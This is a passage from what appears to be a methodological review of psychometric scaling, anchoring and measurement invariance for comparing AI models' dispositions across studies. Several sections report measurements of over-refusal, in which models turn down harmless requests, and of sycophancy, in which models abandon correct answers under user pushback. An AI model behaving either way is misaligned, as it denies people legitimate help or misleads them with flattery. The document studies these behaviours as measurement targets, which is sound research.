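Items can also behave differently across model families. Zheng and Yang looked for DIF between five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five ability benchmarks. They divided the models into two sets, keeping all models uploaded by the same account together. In one set, they adjusted for ability on several dimensions and measured how much each item still favoured particular families. They kept the half of the items with the least DIF, weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty, and used them to rank the models in the other set. Then they swapped the sets and repeated the process. They call the retained items "anchors", but use them to test rankings rather than to link forms.

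Zheng and Yang then took pairs of models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. On four of the five benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of these pairs changed order on the low-DIF items, which was 16.9 to 28.6 percentage points more than on random selections of the same length and mix. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, 33.8% of the pairs changed order on the low-DIF items, about the same as the 34.7% on random selections.

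Overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversing. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. Close pairs within one family also reversed about ten points more often than they did with random selections, so family differences explain only part of the effect. The size of the effect also depends on the ability adjustment, since a different estimator cut the excess to between 7.5 and 23.1 points in the same four benchmarks. Disposition items could show larger family differences because developers deliberately train their models to behave differently, but this study can't show whether they do.

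An evaluator can't rely on a list of suspect items from another panel. Of the items in the top fifth for family DIF in one half of the models, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. Reading the items may not help much in finding suspect ones either. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls, without telling them which was which. None of the ten yes-or-no features, such as whether an item involved space or time, reliably separated the two sets. Human experts might notice subtler patterns, but an evaluator who chooses anchors by reading them still needs to check how the models answer.

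## How well have anchored scales placed AI models so far?

Few researchers have calibrated choices on a panel of AI models, held their locations fixed and then placed new models on the scale. Wang and colleagues did this for dispositions and called the method Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. The method also includes a search for items near a model's halfway point.

They built four separate scales, for refusing harmful requests, avoiding over-refusal, following instructions with constraints, and resisting sycophancy. Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request because it looks dangerous. Sycophancy here means giving up a right answer when the user pushes back. The scored choice is always the desirable one, so a model with a high θ rarely refuses harmless requests on the over-refusal scale and rarely gives in on the sycophancy scale.

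### Building the scales

The over-refusal items started as 1,500 harmless requests, mostly from two public benchmarks. A program gave each request up to three features that tend to trigger refusals. The sycophancy items started as 1,080 factual questions, to which the program added persuasion strategies and follow-up messages. An AI agent generated the follow-ups in advance, so the user's next message is the same whatever the model replies. Real users react to what a model says, but if the simulated user did so, each model would face a different item.

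For each category, the nine panel models answered 500 random combinations. To save money, Wang and colleagues first ran 14 trials per model on each item and dropped the item if no model varied its choice. They ran 26 more trials on the remaining items, for a total of 40 per model. An item became an anchor only if at least one panel model made the scored choice between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 416 anchors for sycophancy, 299 for over-refusal, 293 for harmful requests and 183 for instruction following, where most items were too easy or too hard for every panel model.

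They used the Rasch formula and tested that choice by hiding a tenth of the results and predicting them from the rest. The 2PL fitted the visible results better but predicted the hidden ones worse in all four categories. This doesn't contradict the large differences in discrimination that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found with up to 192 models, because nine models are too few to estimate hundreds of discriminations.

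The estimation method also affects the scale. Wang and colleagues estimated the models' and items' positions together. When they instead assumed a bell curve for the models' positions, as psychometricians usually do for people, a typical item moved by 0.14 to 0.26 logits. Part of that movement came from the whole scale stretching or shrinking by about a tenth. A gap of 2 logits between two models could therefore become 1.8 or 2.2 without any change in their answers.

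### Leaving out one model at a time

Removing one panel model and recalibrating on the other eight moves the items more than it moves the removed model's own placement. The researchers also simulated panels that followed the Rasch formula exactly, which shows how far the items would move through sampling error alone. All figures are in logits.

| Scale | Panel's range | Typical item shift | Shift expected from sampling | Largest shift in a model's placement |
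|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 0.115 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Over-refusal | −1.27 to 0.81 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Instruction following | −1.25 to 0.96 | 0.123 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Sycophancy resistance | −2.44 to 2.18 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.082 |

The panel covers 4.6 logits on the sycophancy scale, a hundredfold difference in odds. The largest shift in a placement was 0.082 logits, less than 2% of that range.

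The items, however, moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as sampling predicts. Wang and colleagues say this suggests that the models depart from the Rasch formula, but that the test can't show how. For instance, more than one disposition may be affecting the answers. In every category, at least one item moved by more than 10 logits, probably because of the rule for choosing anchors. If only one panel model varied its choice on an item, removing that model leaves eight that always make the same choice, and the item no longer has a finite location.

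This is also a fairly easy test. The panel has three Qwen models, three Gemma models, two from Mistral and one that DeepSeek's R1 helped to train. When one Gemma model is removed, two closely related models remain. Removing a whole family would be a harder test, and replacing the panel would be harder still. The researchers say their result doesn't establish what would happen with a different panel.

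### Five models from new families

A better test is to place models that had no part in the calibration. Wang and colleagues chose five, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from families that the panel didn't include. They placed each model twice, once using its answers to every anchor and once using a simulated adaptive test. The adaptive test began with five items spread along the scale, then repeatedly added the most informative item left. It stopped once the estimate had changed by less than 0.02 logits three times in a row, or after 55 items.

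| Model | Over-refusal, short test | Over-refusal, all anchors | Sycophancy, short test | Sycophancy, all anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| granite-4.1-8b | −0.56 | −0.54 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| phi-4 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −1.41 | −1.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.81 | −2.20 | 2.40 | 2.47 |

By the full estimates, Falcon refuses harmless requests far more readily than Olmo. If Falcon answers an item half the time, the Rasch formula predicts that Olmo will answer it 93% of the time. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the version of phi-4 that reasons before answering, resists pressure much better than phi-4 but also refuses more harmless requests.

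The short tests put the five models in the right order on over-refusal, but on sycophancy they reversed the top two and the bottom two. Because the models answered partly different items, these results give some idea of how precise such comparisons can be. For the seven of the ten placements in the table that fell inside the panel's range, the short-test estimate differed from the full estimate by 0.20 logits on average. If the errors of two models are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 0.3 logits, so the models should be about 0.6 logits apart before an evaluator relies on their order. This is only a rough guide because it is based on just seven placements.

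Across all four scales, seven of the 20 estimates from all the anchors fell outside the panel's range, and in those cases the short-test estimates were sometimes far off. Falcon's short-test estimate for refusing harmful requests was 4.91, compared with 3.60 from all the anchors, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's for resisting sycophancy was 1.78, compared with 3.13.

Chance is unlikely to explain the second miss. Even the shortest test includes three adaptively chosen items with 40 trials each, so the standard error is only about 0.2 logits if those items lie near the estimate. More probably, the model gave in on the selected items more often than its other answers predict. An adaptive test chooses items near its current estimate, so once a few unusual items have pulled the estimate down, the test may never include the items that would correct it.

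The length limit on answers nearly caused a bigger error. At first, the limit cut off 95.7% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's sycophancy answers and 81% of Falcon's. After the researchers raised the limit and reran the tests, those figures fell to 8.1% and 1.9%. On instruction following, 48.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers were still incomplete, so its placement there is probably too low. Models that reason at length can fail an anchor for reasons unrelated to their dispositions, and researchers cannot detect this from the fitted θ.

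### Extending the scale

When a model falls outside the panel's range, as Falcon did on refusals of harmful requests, the method generates about 50 new items near the model's halfway point. Placing these items on the scale takes 18,000 answers from the panel. The researchers then re-estimate the new model's θ from the old and new items together. They did this for six of the seven placements outside the range.

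| Scale and model | All anchors | All anchors plus new items | Short test | Short test plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, Falcon | −2.20 | −2.22 | −1.81 | −2.34 |
| Sycophancy, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3.13 | 2.96 | 1.78 | 2.35 |
| Harmful requests, Falcon | 3.60 | 3.28 | 4.91 | 3.12 |
| Harmful requests, phi-4 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| Harmful requests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 2.01 |
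| Instruction following, Falcon | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 1.99 |

The extension works well for Falcon's over-refusal. The two final estimates are 0.12 logits apart, and both are about a logit below the lowest panel model. The panel's responses could also locate the new items fairly well, because even the panel models sometimes refuse them. On an item at −2.2 logits, the lowest panel model would answer about 72% of the time and the highest about 95%.

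The sycophancy placement remains unsettled. The estimate for Phi-4-reasoning-plus is 2.96 or 2.35 logits, depending on which old items are combined with the new ones. The stated standard errors, 0.022 and 0.040, are far too small to explain the difference of 0.61. They are calculated as if the item locations were exact and the Rasch formula held, so they leave out what is probably the main source of error. Both estimates are above the panel's highest model, at 2.18, so that part of the order seems right, but the lead could be 0.17 or 0.78 logits. It is also unclear whether Phi-4-reasoning-plus resists pressure better than Falcon, which is at 2.47.

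In ordinary use, the method might never have extended the scale. It does so only if the running estimate leaves the panel's range by more than half a logit, which here means going above 2.68. The short test stopped at 1.78, inside the range, so an evaluator would have had no warning. The researchers knew the model belonged outside the range only because they had also run all 416 anchors. A simple precaution is to give every new model a few items from the far ends of the scale, even when they count as uninformative under the adaptive rule.

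An AI model also graded the answers on every scale except instruction following. Wang and colleagues argue that a biased grader would shift all scores in a category by the same amount, leaving comparisons unaffected. That may be too optimistic, since changing the grader in the multilingual safety study shifted one model's result more than twice as far as another's.

### Adding benchmarks to an ability scale

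A panel of nine models is small, but tests of ability provide better evidence from larger panels. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) used fixed-parameter calibration to add benchmarks to a scale one at a time. It had results for 395 models on the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and for 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU.

They began by fitting a 2PL with several ability dimensions to one dataset. They grouped its questions by their fitted properties and took the most typical question from each group as an anchor. For each later dataset, they estimated the properties of its questions while holding those of all earlier anchors fixed, then chose new anchors in the same way. A test model answered only the anchors, and the researchers used its estimated abilities to predict its accuracy on the whole newest dataset.

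With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The error stayed about the same as the chain grew, and concurrent calibration was about as accurate. For comparison, a random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points on average for a model that gets 60% right.

The fitted scale had a modest advantage over random questions in ranking models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the predicted and true rankings correlated at 0.94 with 100 anchors per dataset, compared with 0.91 for random questions. With 25 anchors, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.82. On MMLU, the fitted scale had no advantage with either number of anchors. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from asking enough questions.

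Habba and colleagues also found that choosing the questions with the highest discrimination gave much larger errors than choosing typical ones, because the most discriminating questions were bunched together in one part of the range. On the leaderboard, 25 calibration models were too few for stable predictions and about 100 were enough, although 25 sufficed on MMLU. These numbers suggest that an evaluator who wants to fit a 2PL to dispositions will need at least dozens of models. They don't show that Wang and colleagues' panel of nine is too small, because Habba and colleagues fitted a more demanding formula than Rasch.

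The study measured ability, and its models had all answered the full datasets before the researchers hid part of the results. It shows that fixed anchors can keep a growing benchmark on one scale when conditions are stable, but leaves open whether they can do so when developers are training their models to behave differently on the choices being measured.

### What a fitted scale adds near the ceiling

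In many safety tests, most models pass nearly every item, a problem that is less common in ability tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that, of 77 models that answered the 1,000 prompts of the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 responded safely more than 95% of the time. The θ estimates for these 67 models from the fitted 2PL ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper presents this spread as extra resolution, noting that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units.

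Most of that spread comes from converting the scores to log-odds. On 1,000 prompts, the two scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one. Their log-odds are 3.1 and 6.9, which puts the models 3.8 logits apart without any fitting. The fitted θ values and the raw scores ranked the models almost identically on every benchmark in the study, with correlations of at least 0.97.

The data support the order of the extremes, since a difference between 43 unsafe responses and one is far too large to be chance, but they can't support fine distinctions among the safest models. If one model gives one unsafe response and another gives three, their log-odds differ by 1.1, but the difference of two responses has a standard error of about two. If the rates held, running every prompt ten times would give counts of about 10 and 30, a difference of about three standard errors.

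The length of the spread also depends on a prior. The study estimates θ as the most probable value given the answers and a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At that value, the pull of the prior exactly balances the data:

θ = Σ_j a_j(x_j − P_j)

Here x_j is 1 for a safe response, and P_j is the probability of a safe response under the fitted formula. For a model at 6.06, the sum on the right must equal 6.06. If every discrimination were 1 and the model gave one unsafe response, the expected number of unsafe responses at that θ would therefore be about seven. Without the prior, the estimate would rise by about two units, to the θ where the expected number is one. At the other end of the spread, the prior has almost no effect because 43 unsafe responses outweigh it.

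The study gives a formula for the standard error of θ but doesn't report its values for these models. Under the same assumptions, the standard error is about 0.35 at the top of the range. That is small compared with a spread of 4.87, but the calculation assumes that the item estimates and the prior are correct.

Grading errors also matter more near the ceiling. An AI judge graded these responses, and only those with the highest rating counted as safe. If the judge wrongly marks down 0.5% of safe responses, the best model's count of unsafe responses rises from one to about six, and its log-odds of a safe response fall by 1.8. For a model with 43 unsafe responses, the log-odds fall by only about 0.1. An evaluator who wants to compare the safest models should look for items on which they sometimes fail, and have people check the few failures that decide the ranking.

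The same study simulated adaptive tests, which select items separately for each model, on groups of ten models left out of the calibration. It then compared the models' resulting ranking with their ranking on the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of 5,694 items were enough for an average rank correlation of 0.91. The Red Team benchmark needed 51 of its 1,000 items. Randomly chosen items did as well as the adaptive tests on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where they reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive tests were still at 0.82 with 3,000.

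A correlation of 0.90 can also occur when many models are out of order. If ten models are ranked and each swaps places with a neighbour (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the new order still has a correlation of 0.94 with the old one. These short tests can separate the safest models from the least safe, but not models that are close together.

### The comparison that is still missing

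As of October 2026, no published study appears to link the dispositions of frontier models that actually answered partly different sets of choices. Wang and colleagues come closest, but their largest model has 72 billion parameters and their new ones at most 14 billion. In the red-teaming data, every model answered the same prompts. The anchors in the multilingual safety study linked languages, as did those of Dhar and colleagues, who separately calibrated 53 sets of answers, one for each language or combination of language and subject.

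Researchers could test the method on existing records, such as the answers of 77 models to all 400 HarmBench items. They could split the models by developer, hide answers until the two groups share only 20 or 40 items, link the scales through those items, and compare the resulting placements with those from the complete records. Splitting by developer would be a harder and more realistic test than splitting at random, because models from one company may share quirks that don't average out. But because one project collected all the answers, the test couldn't measure how much error arises when two teams use different prompts, settings and graders.

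## Can models be compared without any common items?

If two teams share neither items nor models, their models' answers alone can't link their scales. The main alternative to anchors is a rubric, a written description of each level of a disposition, with examples. A rater reads an item and uses the rubric to place it on the scale before any model has answered it. If both teams use the same rubric, their items should in principle be on one scale.

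Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used this approach for abilities in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics with levels from 0 to 5+ and had a language model apply them to 16,108 test questions. They object that item estimates from panels depend heavily on which AI systems and benchmarks supplied the data. With a rubric, an evaluator can place a single model on the scale by itself, and its score stays the same when other models are added. They also call their worked examples "anchors", but no model has to answer them.

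### An interval for each item

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extended the method to dispositions, using levels from −3 to +3, with 0 for no bias. Because a model can go wrong by having too much or too little of a disposition, each item gets a lower limit, b_l, and an upper limit, b_u. A model should make the scored choice if its θ lies between them. The response model multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one, which is why they call it bilogistic:

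P(x = 1) = S(a′(θ − b_l)) × S(a′(b_u − θ)) / S(a′r)²

Here S(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), r is half the width of the interval, and a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1.

The last two parts correct the plain product, which would peak at only 39% with a = 1 and an interval one level wide. Dividing by S(a′r)² raises the peak to 100%, and a′ makes the curve steeper when the interval is narrow. At either limit the probability is then between 50% and 57%, so a limit means roughly what an item location means in the 2PL. If one limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the 2PL.

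In one of their risk-aversion items, a researcher can have $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth $387 on average, so the scored choice is the certain $500. GPT-4.1, which rated the items, gave this one the interval from −1 to +3. In other words, a mildly risk-seeking model should still take the $500, but a strongly risk-seeking one should gamble. With a = 1, r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65, which gives these probabilities:

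| θ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the certain $500 | 4% | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% |

Only the left half of the table makes sense. An extremely risk-averse model has no reason to turn down the certain $500, yet the formula predicts that it will do so almost half the time. The rating scale stops at +3, so GPT-4.1 had to record +3 as this item's upper limit, even though the item has no real one. A model that always played safe would pass the items with a recorded upper limit of +3 and fail those with a limit of +2, so the formula would tend to place it at about 2.5, however extreme it was. Raters could avoid this by recording an infinite upper limit for items that have no real one.

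Rounding causes another error. GPT-4.1 had to record the last whole level at which a model would still make the scored choice more than half the time. If a model at −1 would do so and a model at −2 would not, the level at which a model makes the choice exactly half the time is between −2 and −1, but the formula puts it at −1. This pulls estimates towards zero, by about half a level on average if the true halfway points are evenly spread.

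### Pushing twelve models up and down

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built 1,412 easy three-option items for four dispositions: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). They tested ten open-weight models from six families, plus GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered once without a system prompt and once under each of seven prompts, which pushed the disposition to levels from −3 to +3. The +2 prompt for risk aversion told the model to play safe unless the stakes were high, such as when the risky option was worth more than twice as much on average.

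Most models changed their behaviour as instructed. Across 12 models and four dispositions, 37 of the 48 correlations between the prompted level and the estimated level were at least 0.9. Introversion was the exception. Only four of its 12 correlations were that high, and one, for a Nemotron model, was as low as 0.12.

Estimated levels can be wrong even when the correlation is high. Llama 3.2's correlation for ultracrepidarianism was 0.95, but its estimated level stayed below zero even under the +3 prompt. The prompts also describe the same levels as the rubrics, so this experiment mainly shows that instructions change a model's estimated level.

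The results without a prompt matter more for comparing models, and they are less convincing. For risk aversion, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a pseudo-R² of 0.12 or less for 11 of the 12 models. A value of 0 usually means that the formula predicts no better than a single pass rate for all items. A nearly neutral model passes most items, so a low value doesn't prove that the intervals are wrong. But GPT-4o and o1 both came out at −1.34, which is not neutral, with a pseudo-R² slightly below zero. Their standard error was only 0.02, which would make these placements look very precise if read alone. Llama 3.2 came out at −2.79 without a prompt but at −0.27 when told to seek the largest possible payoff, which should have made it more risk-seeking.

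They also tested whether the intervals help predict answers on other tasks. For each model, they trained a program to predict which items the model would get right from ratings of the abilities each item requires, with or without the model's disposition intervals. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a random item the model got right above a random item it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

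One test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. Adding the ultracrepidarianism intervals raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six benchmarks not designed around a disposition, adding intervals for three dispositions raised the average AUROC by 0.019 when the program was tested on a benchmark it hadn't trained on (p = 0.007). When it had trained on items from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

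These gains are small, but they suggest that the intervals carry some information about how models respond. They don't show that two models' θ values are comparable, because the program used the items' intervals and each model's own past answers.

### Twenty-eight dispositions and one check

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026), Romero, Li and colleagues released rubrics and items for 28 dispositions, including risk aversion, need for power, cooperativeness and the Big Five personality traits. GPT-4o generated 8,376 items, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels and stored with its intended interval. GPT-5.1 then rated the items using the same rubrics, without seeing those intervals.

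Of the 8,374 ratings that the researchers could read, 30.5% matched the stored interval exactly, and 83.2% were within one level at both ends. On average, the rated and stored intervals shared 80% of the levels that either one covered. Among the large sets of items, exact agreement was highest for cooperativeness (62.1%) and lowest for psychopathy (6.2%).

The 83.2% was easy to reach because there were only six possible stored intervals, used equally often. Three ran from −3 up to 0, +1 or +2, for items that test for too much of the disposition. The other three ran from −2, −1 or 0 up to +3, for items that test for too little. A rater that could tell only which kind of item it was looking at, and always gave the middle interval for that kind, would match exactly 33.3% of the time and be within one level every time, beating GPT-5.1 on both measures. So the agreement rates don't show that GPT-5.1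 can tell a mild bias from a strong one. A better test would be the correlation between stored and rated limits, calculated separately for each kind of item.

Part of the disagreement may come from the rubrics' wording. In the risk-aversion rubric, level −1 contains tasks that a decision-maker "will FAIL" if its bias reaches −1, but the next sentence describes a mildly risk-seeking decision-maker who "would still solve the task". The two readings put the limit one level apart.

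Romero and colleagues say that the check compares the generator with the rater and doesn't estimate the disposition of any AI system. Both the items and the ratings came from the rubrics, so there is no independent record of the right interval. Two OpenAI models could also misread a rubric in the same way and agree perfectly.

### Estimating the conversion by judgement

Using judgement in place of answers is an old idea in testing. *How to Equate Tests with Little or No Data* (Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky, 1992) reviewed studies in which experts predicted how hard questions would be. The predictions explained from less than 20% to 72% of the variation in difficulty, depending on the test. In an early set of studies, raters were good at judging the relative difficulty of questions but poor at judging absolute difficulty.

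That weakness matters for linking because the shift *B* in the conversion θ_X = *A*θ_Y + *B* depends on absolute levels, and *B* usually determines which team's models come out as more cautious. Mislevy and colleagues also note that an evaluator can make a link based on answers as precise as she likes by testing more people, but a link based on item descriptions is only as good as the relation between the descriptions and the items' behaviour.

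A psychometrician at an American medical testing organisation proposed in 2025 that language models could estimate *A* and *B*. Each form is still calibrated separately from real answers, but imaginary test-takers replace the common items. Three OpenAI models read each question and predicted how likely a typical member of five groups would be to answer it correctly: medical students in each of four years, and first-year residents. Each pairing of a model with a group is one imaginary test-taker, which makes 15. A test-taker's predictions for each form, averaged over 50 repetitions, give it a θ on that form's scale. Applying mean/sigma to these θ values instead of to item locations gives *A* and *B*.

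The test used about 220 questions from a medical licensing exam that some 1,500 people had taken. The researcher calibrated all the questions together and then split them into two artificial forms, so the true values were *A* = 1 and *B* = 0. The estimates of *A* were off by at most 0.03. The error in *B* reached 0.11 when the forms' average difficulties differed by 0.25, and fell below 0.05 only when they differed by 0.10 or less. When the researcher resampled the questions and predictions, the middle 95% of the estimates of *B* spanned up to 0.45, on a scale where test-takers have a standard deviation of 1.

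Each imaginary student must get the same θ on both forms once the scales are linked, though the students don't have to resemble real ones. The error in *B* suggests that they got slightly different θs on the two forms, and that the language models only partly allowed for the difference in difficulty. An evaluator of dispositions could ask a language model how often a typical cautious assistant would confirm a user's mistake, but the medical results provide little evidence about whether it could answer that well.

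### Testing a rubric with a few anchors

An anchor link requires items that work the same way for both groups of models. A rubric doesn't need any item to appear twice, so a team can write new items whenever old ones leak, but the levels the rater assigns have to match how models respond. *RIDE* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they will. It found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between human difficulty ratings of 2,000 mathematics questions and the difficulties estimated from 35 language models' answers. Those questions tested ability, and the ratings didn't come from a rubric of this kind, so the match may be better or worse for dispositions.

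Rating errors distort the comparison when they differ between the forms. This can happen when the forms have different raters, or when a rater misjudges one kind of content. If the rater instead places every item half a level too high, every model moves up by half a level and the differences between models don't change.

Suppose team X tests risk aversion with lotteries and team Y with travel decisions, and both use the same rubric and rater. To check the ratings, the teams pick four items of each kind and have a small panel of models answer all eight. They choose items with only one real limit and score the safer option every time. An item's limit is then its ordinary location, so they can calibrate the items with the Rasch formula. These are invented results, in logits:

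| Limit according to the rubric | Lottery items | Travel items |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| +2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Average | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The ratings correlate with the estimated locations at 0.97 across the eight items, but the travel items are 0.8 logits higher than lottery items with the same rating. Models take the safe option on travel items less often than the rubric predicts, so the rubric places every model on team Y's form 0.8 logits too low. Rating more travel items the same way wouldn't reveal or correct this error, but the eight anchors do both.

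Real ratings will probably scatter more than these. If the items scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error of the offset is 0.35 with four anchors of each kind and 0.16 with 20 of each. The teams also have to make the usual anchor assumption that the eight items work the same way for the panel as for the models they want to compare. A quicker check is to give one model both complete forms and see whether the rubric places it at the same level on each.

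An evaluator can combine ratings with answers. Mislevy and colleagues treat a prediction from an item's features as a prior for its location, with a spread based on how far such predictions have missed on earlier items. Suppose the anchors show that ratings typically miss by 0.5 logits, and 40 models each answer a new item once, so that their answers locate it with a standard error of about 0.35 logits. The rating should then get about a third of the weight and the answers the rest. If no panel has answered an item, the evaluator has only the rating, and she should include its error of 0.5 logits in the standard error of any model she places with that item. Mislevy and colleagues warn that treating such predictions as exact understates the uncertainty and can bias the results.

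## Does a shared scale show that the models share a disposition?

A linking method returns values of *A* and *B* even when the anchors measure different things in the two panels. In the earlier four-anchor example, both teams found the same order of locations. Suppose team Y had found the opposite order, with the first anchor at 0.8 and the last at −1.2. The items that panel X's models confirmed most readily would be the ones that panel Y's models confirmed least readily, so the two panels could hardly be responding to the same thing. Mean/sigma would still give *A* = 1.25 and *B* = 0.5, because reversing the order changes neither the average nor the standard deviation of the locations. If the discriminations were the same as before, the Stocking–Lord loss would be zero, because that method compares only the sums of the anchors' curves.

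Plotting one set of locations against the other would show this at once. The problem is harder to notice when the items fall in the same order in both panels for different reasons. One panel's models might confirm users' mistakes out of deference, and the other's because they don't know the right answers. Models in both panels would probably confirm obscure mistakes more often than glaring ones.

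### What each level of invariance permits

Psychometricians call the missing condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, g for the group and F for the distribution of the answers. At each level of the trait, the answers must have the same distribution in every group, so no item can show DIF.

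Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, using a linear formula for the answer to item i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The loading λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, the intercept α_i is the average answer when the trait is zero, and ε_i is noise. Each step requires more of the formula to match between groups.

| Level | What must match | What an evaluator may compare |
|---|---|---|
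| Configural | Which items measure which dimensions | Structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within a model |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Levels between models |

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* notes that evaluators can't compare scale scores at all if configural invariance fails. With metric invariance, a one-unit increase means the same in each group, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, but the scale's zero point may still differ between groups.

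The levels of invariance also apply to the 2PL, whose log-odds are a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, with the discrimination a acting as the loading and −ab as the intercept. Scalar invariance therefore means that, after linking, every anchor has the same discrimination a and location b in both panels.

To see why levels need more than differences do, suppose the Rasch formula holds except that something about model B's training adds c_j to its log-odds on item j. If B has a disposition of θ_B1 under one system prompt and θ_B2 under another, its log-odds differ by

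(θ_B2 − b_j + c_j) − (θ_B1 − b_j + c_j) = θ_B2 − θ_B1

so c_j cancels out, provided that it is the same under both prompts. The difference between B under the first prompt and model A is

(θ_B1 − b_j + c_j) − (θ_A − b_j) = θ_B1 − θ_A + c_j

and here c_j remains. An evaluator could correctly report that the second prompt made B half a logit more deferential and still be wrong about whether B is more deferential than A.

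### Tests written for people

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving AI models tests designed for people and instead develop tests for AI. A psychological test's loadings are estimated on a particular human population, and they see no reason to expect the same loadings in a language model.

To demonstrate this, they gave GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, should measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, which means the trait accounted for about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variance in their answers. In GPT-4's answers, the loading was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance, and none of the item's loadings on the five traits reached 0.3.

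This evidence is weaker than it looks because all 100 runs came from the same model, whereas people differ from one another in open-mindedness. Even if GPT-4 had a perfectly stable level of open-mindedness, its runs would differ only through random sampling and the earlier answers kept in the conversation, so one would still expect a low loading. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and add that other ways of creating variation, such as assigning personas, also failed to produce invariance with people.

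*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with AI models that imitated particular individuals. When the models received only demographic information, two of the four, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b, showed configural invariance with the human answers on a Big Five questionnaire. DeepSeek V4-Flash did so only after one item was removed. Qwen 3.5 Plus also needed items removed, including four reverse-worded ones from the agreeableness scale, and it failed the test outright when given a different kind of background information. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a structure found in one model will hold in another.

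### Forward and reversed statements

The best evidence about differences between AI models comes from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff. They gave 56 models 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item questionnaire, which 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured attitudes to risk, using either questions or choices such as lotteries.

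A forward-worded item for neuroticism is "I worry about things", and a reversed one is "I keep my cool". Meyer and colleagues describe the average answers of a respondent with trait level θ and response bias b, on a scale with midpoint m, as

forward average = θ + b

reversed average = 2m − θ + b

The bias b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content. Elsewhere, b stands for item location, which is unrelated. On a scale from 1 to 5, a neurotic respondent with no bias might average 4 on forward items and 2 on reversed ones. A respondent at the midpoint with a bias of 1 would average 4 on both. A questionnaire with only forward items would give both respondents the same score.

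If the trait and the bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is

Cov(forward, reversed) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. On the five personality scales, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. Without the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items, the model correlations still ran from +0.55 to +0.74. Excluding reversed items that contained a negation hardly changed the results.

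The share of the differences due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation. That gives 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. A high share can come from a large bias or from small differences in the trait. If developers train their models towards similar personalities, even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining differences. Either way, a ranking of the models would mostly reflect bias.

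Across all 29 instruments, Meyer and colleagues compared the share of reversed items with how strongly the items correlated with one another after scoring. The correlation between the two was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. For models, instruments with few or no reversed items had reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait, but agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced instruments. The behavioural tasks followed the same pattern as the questionnaires, so replacing statements with choices doesn't by itself solve the problem.

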